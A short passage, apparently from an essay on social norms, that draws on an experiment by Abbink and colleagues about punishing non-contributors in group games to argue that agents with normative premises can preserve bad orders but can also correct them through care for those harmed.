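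The other reply is that agents with fixed rules preserve bad orders too. Abbink and colleagues' experiment supports this. Most of the people who condemned contributing nothing were condemning the choice that was best for the group, and participants mostly explained their punishments by citing fairness or a wish to raise contributions. Abbink and colleagues also give the example of honour killings, which people commit in the name of a norm. A learner that cared only about its own payoff would at least have no principled reason to continue such a practice if nobody rewarded or punished it.

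This shows that normative premises do not guarantee a good order, but it does not show that agents can do without them. An agent with a mistaken principle can come to see the mistake if it also cares about the people the principle harms. The same experiment provides a little evidence of this. Before judging the contributions, some people saw the record of a real group's 19 earlier rounds. When the group could not punish, people who saw the record were significantly less critical of contributing nothing than people who saw only the instructions. When it could punish, the difference was not significant, and the more punishment people had seen, the more strongly they condemned those who gave nothing.
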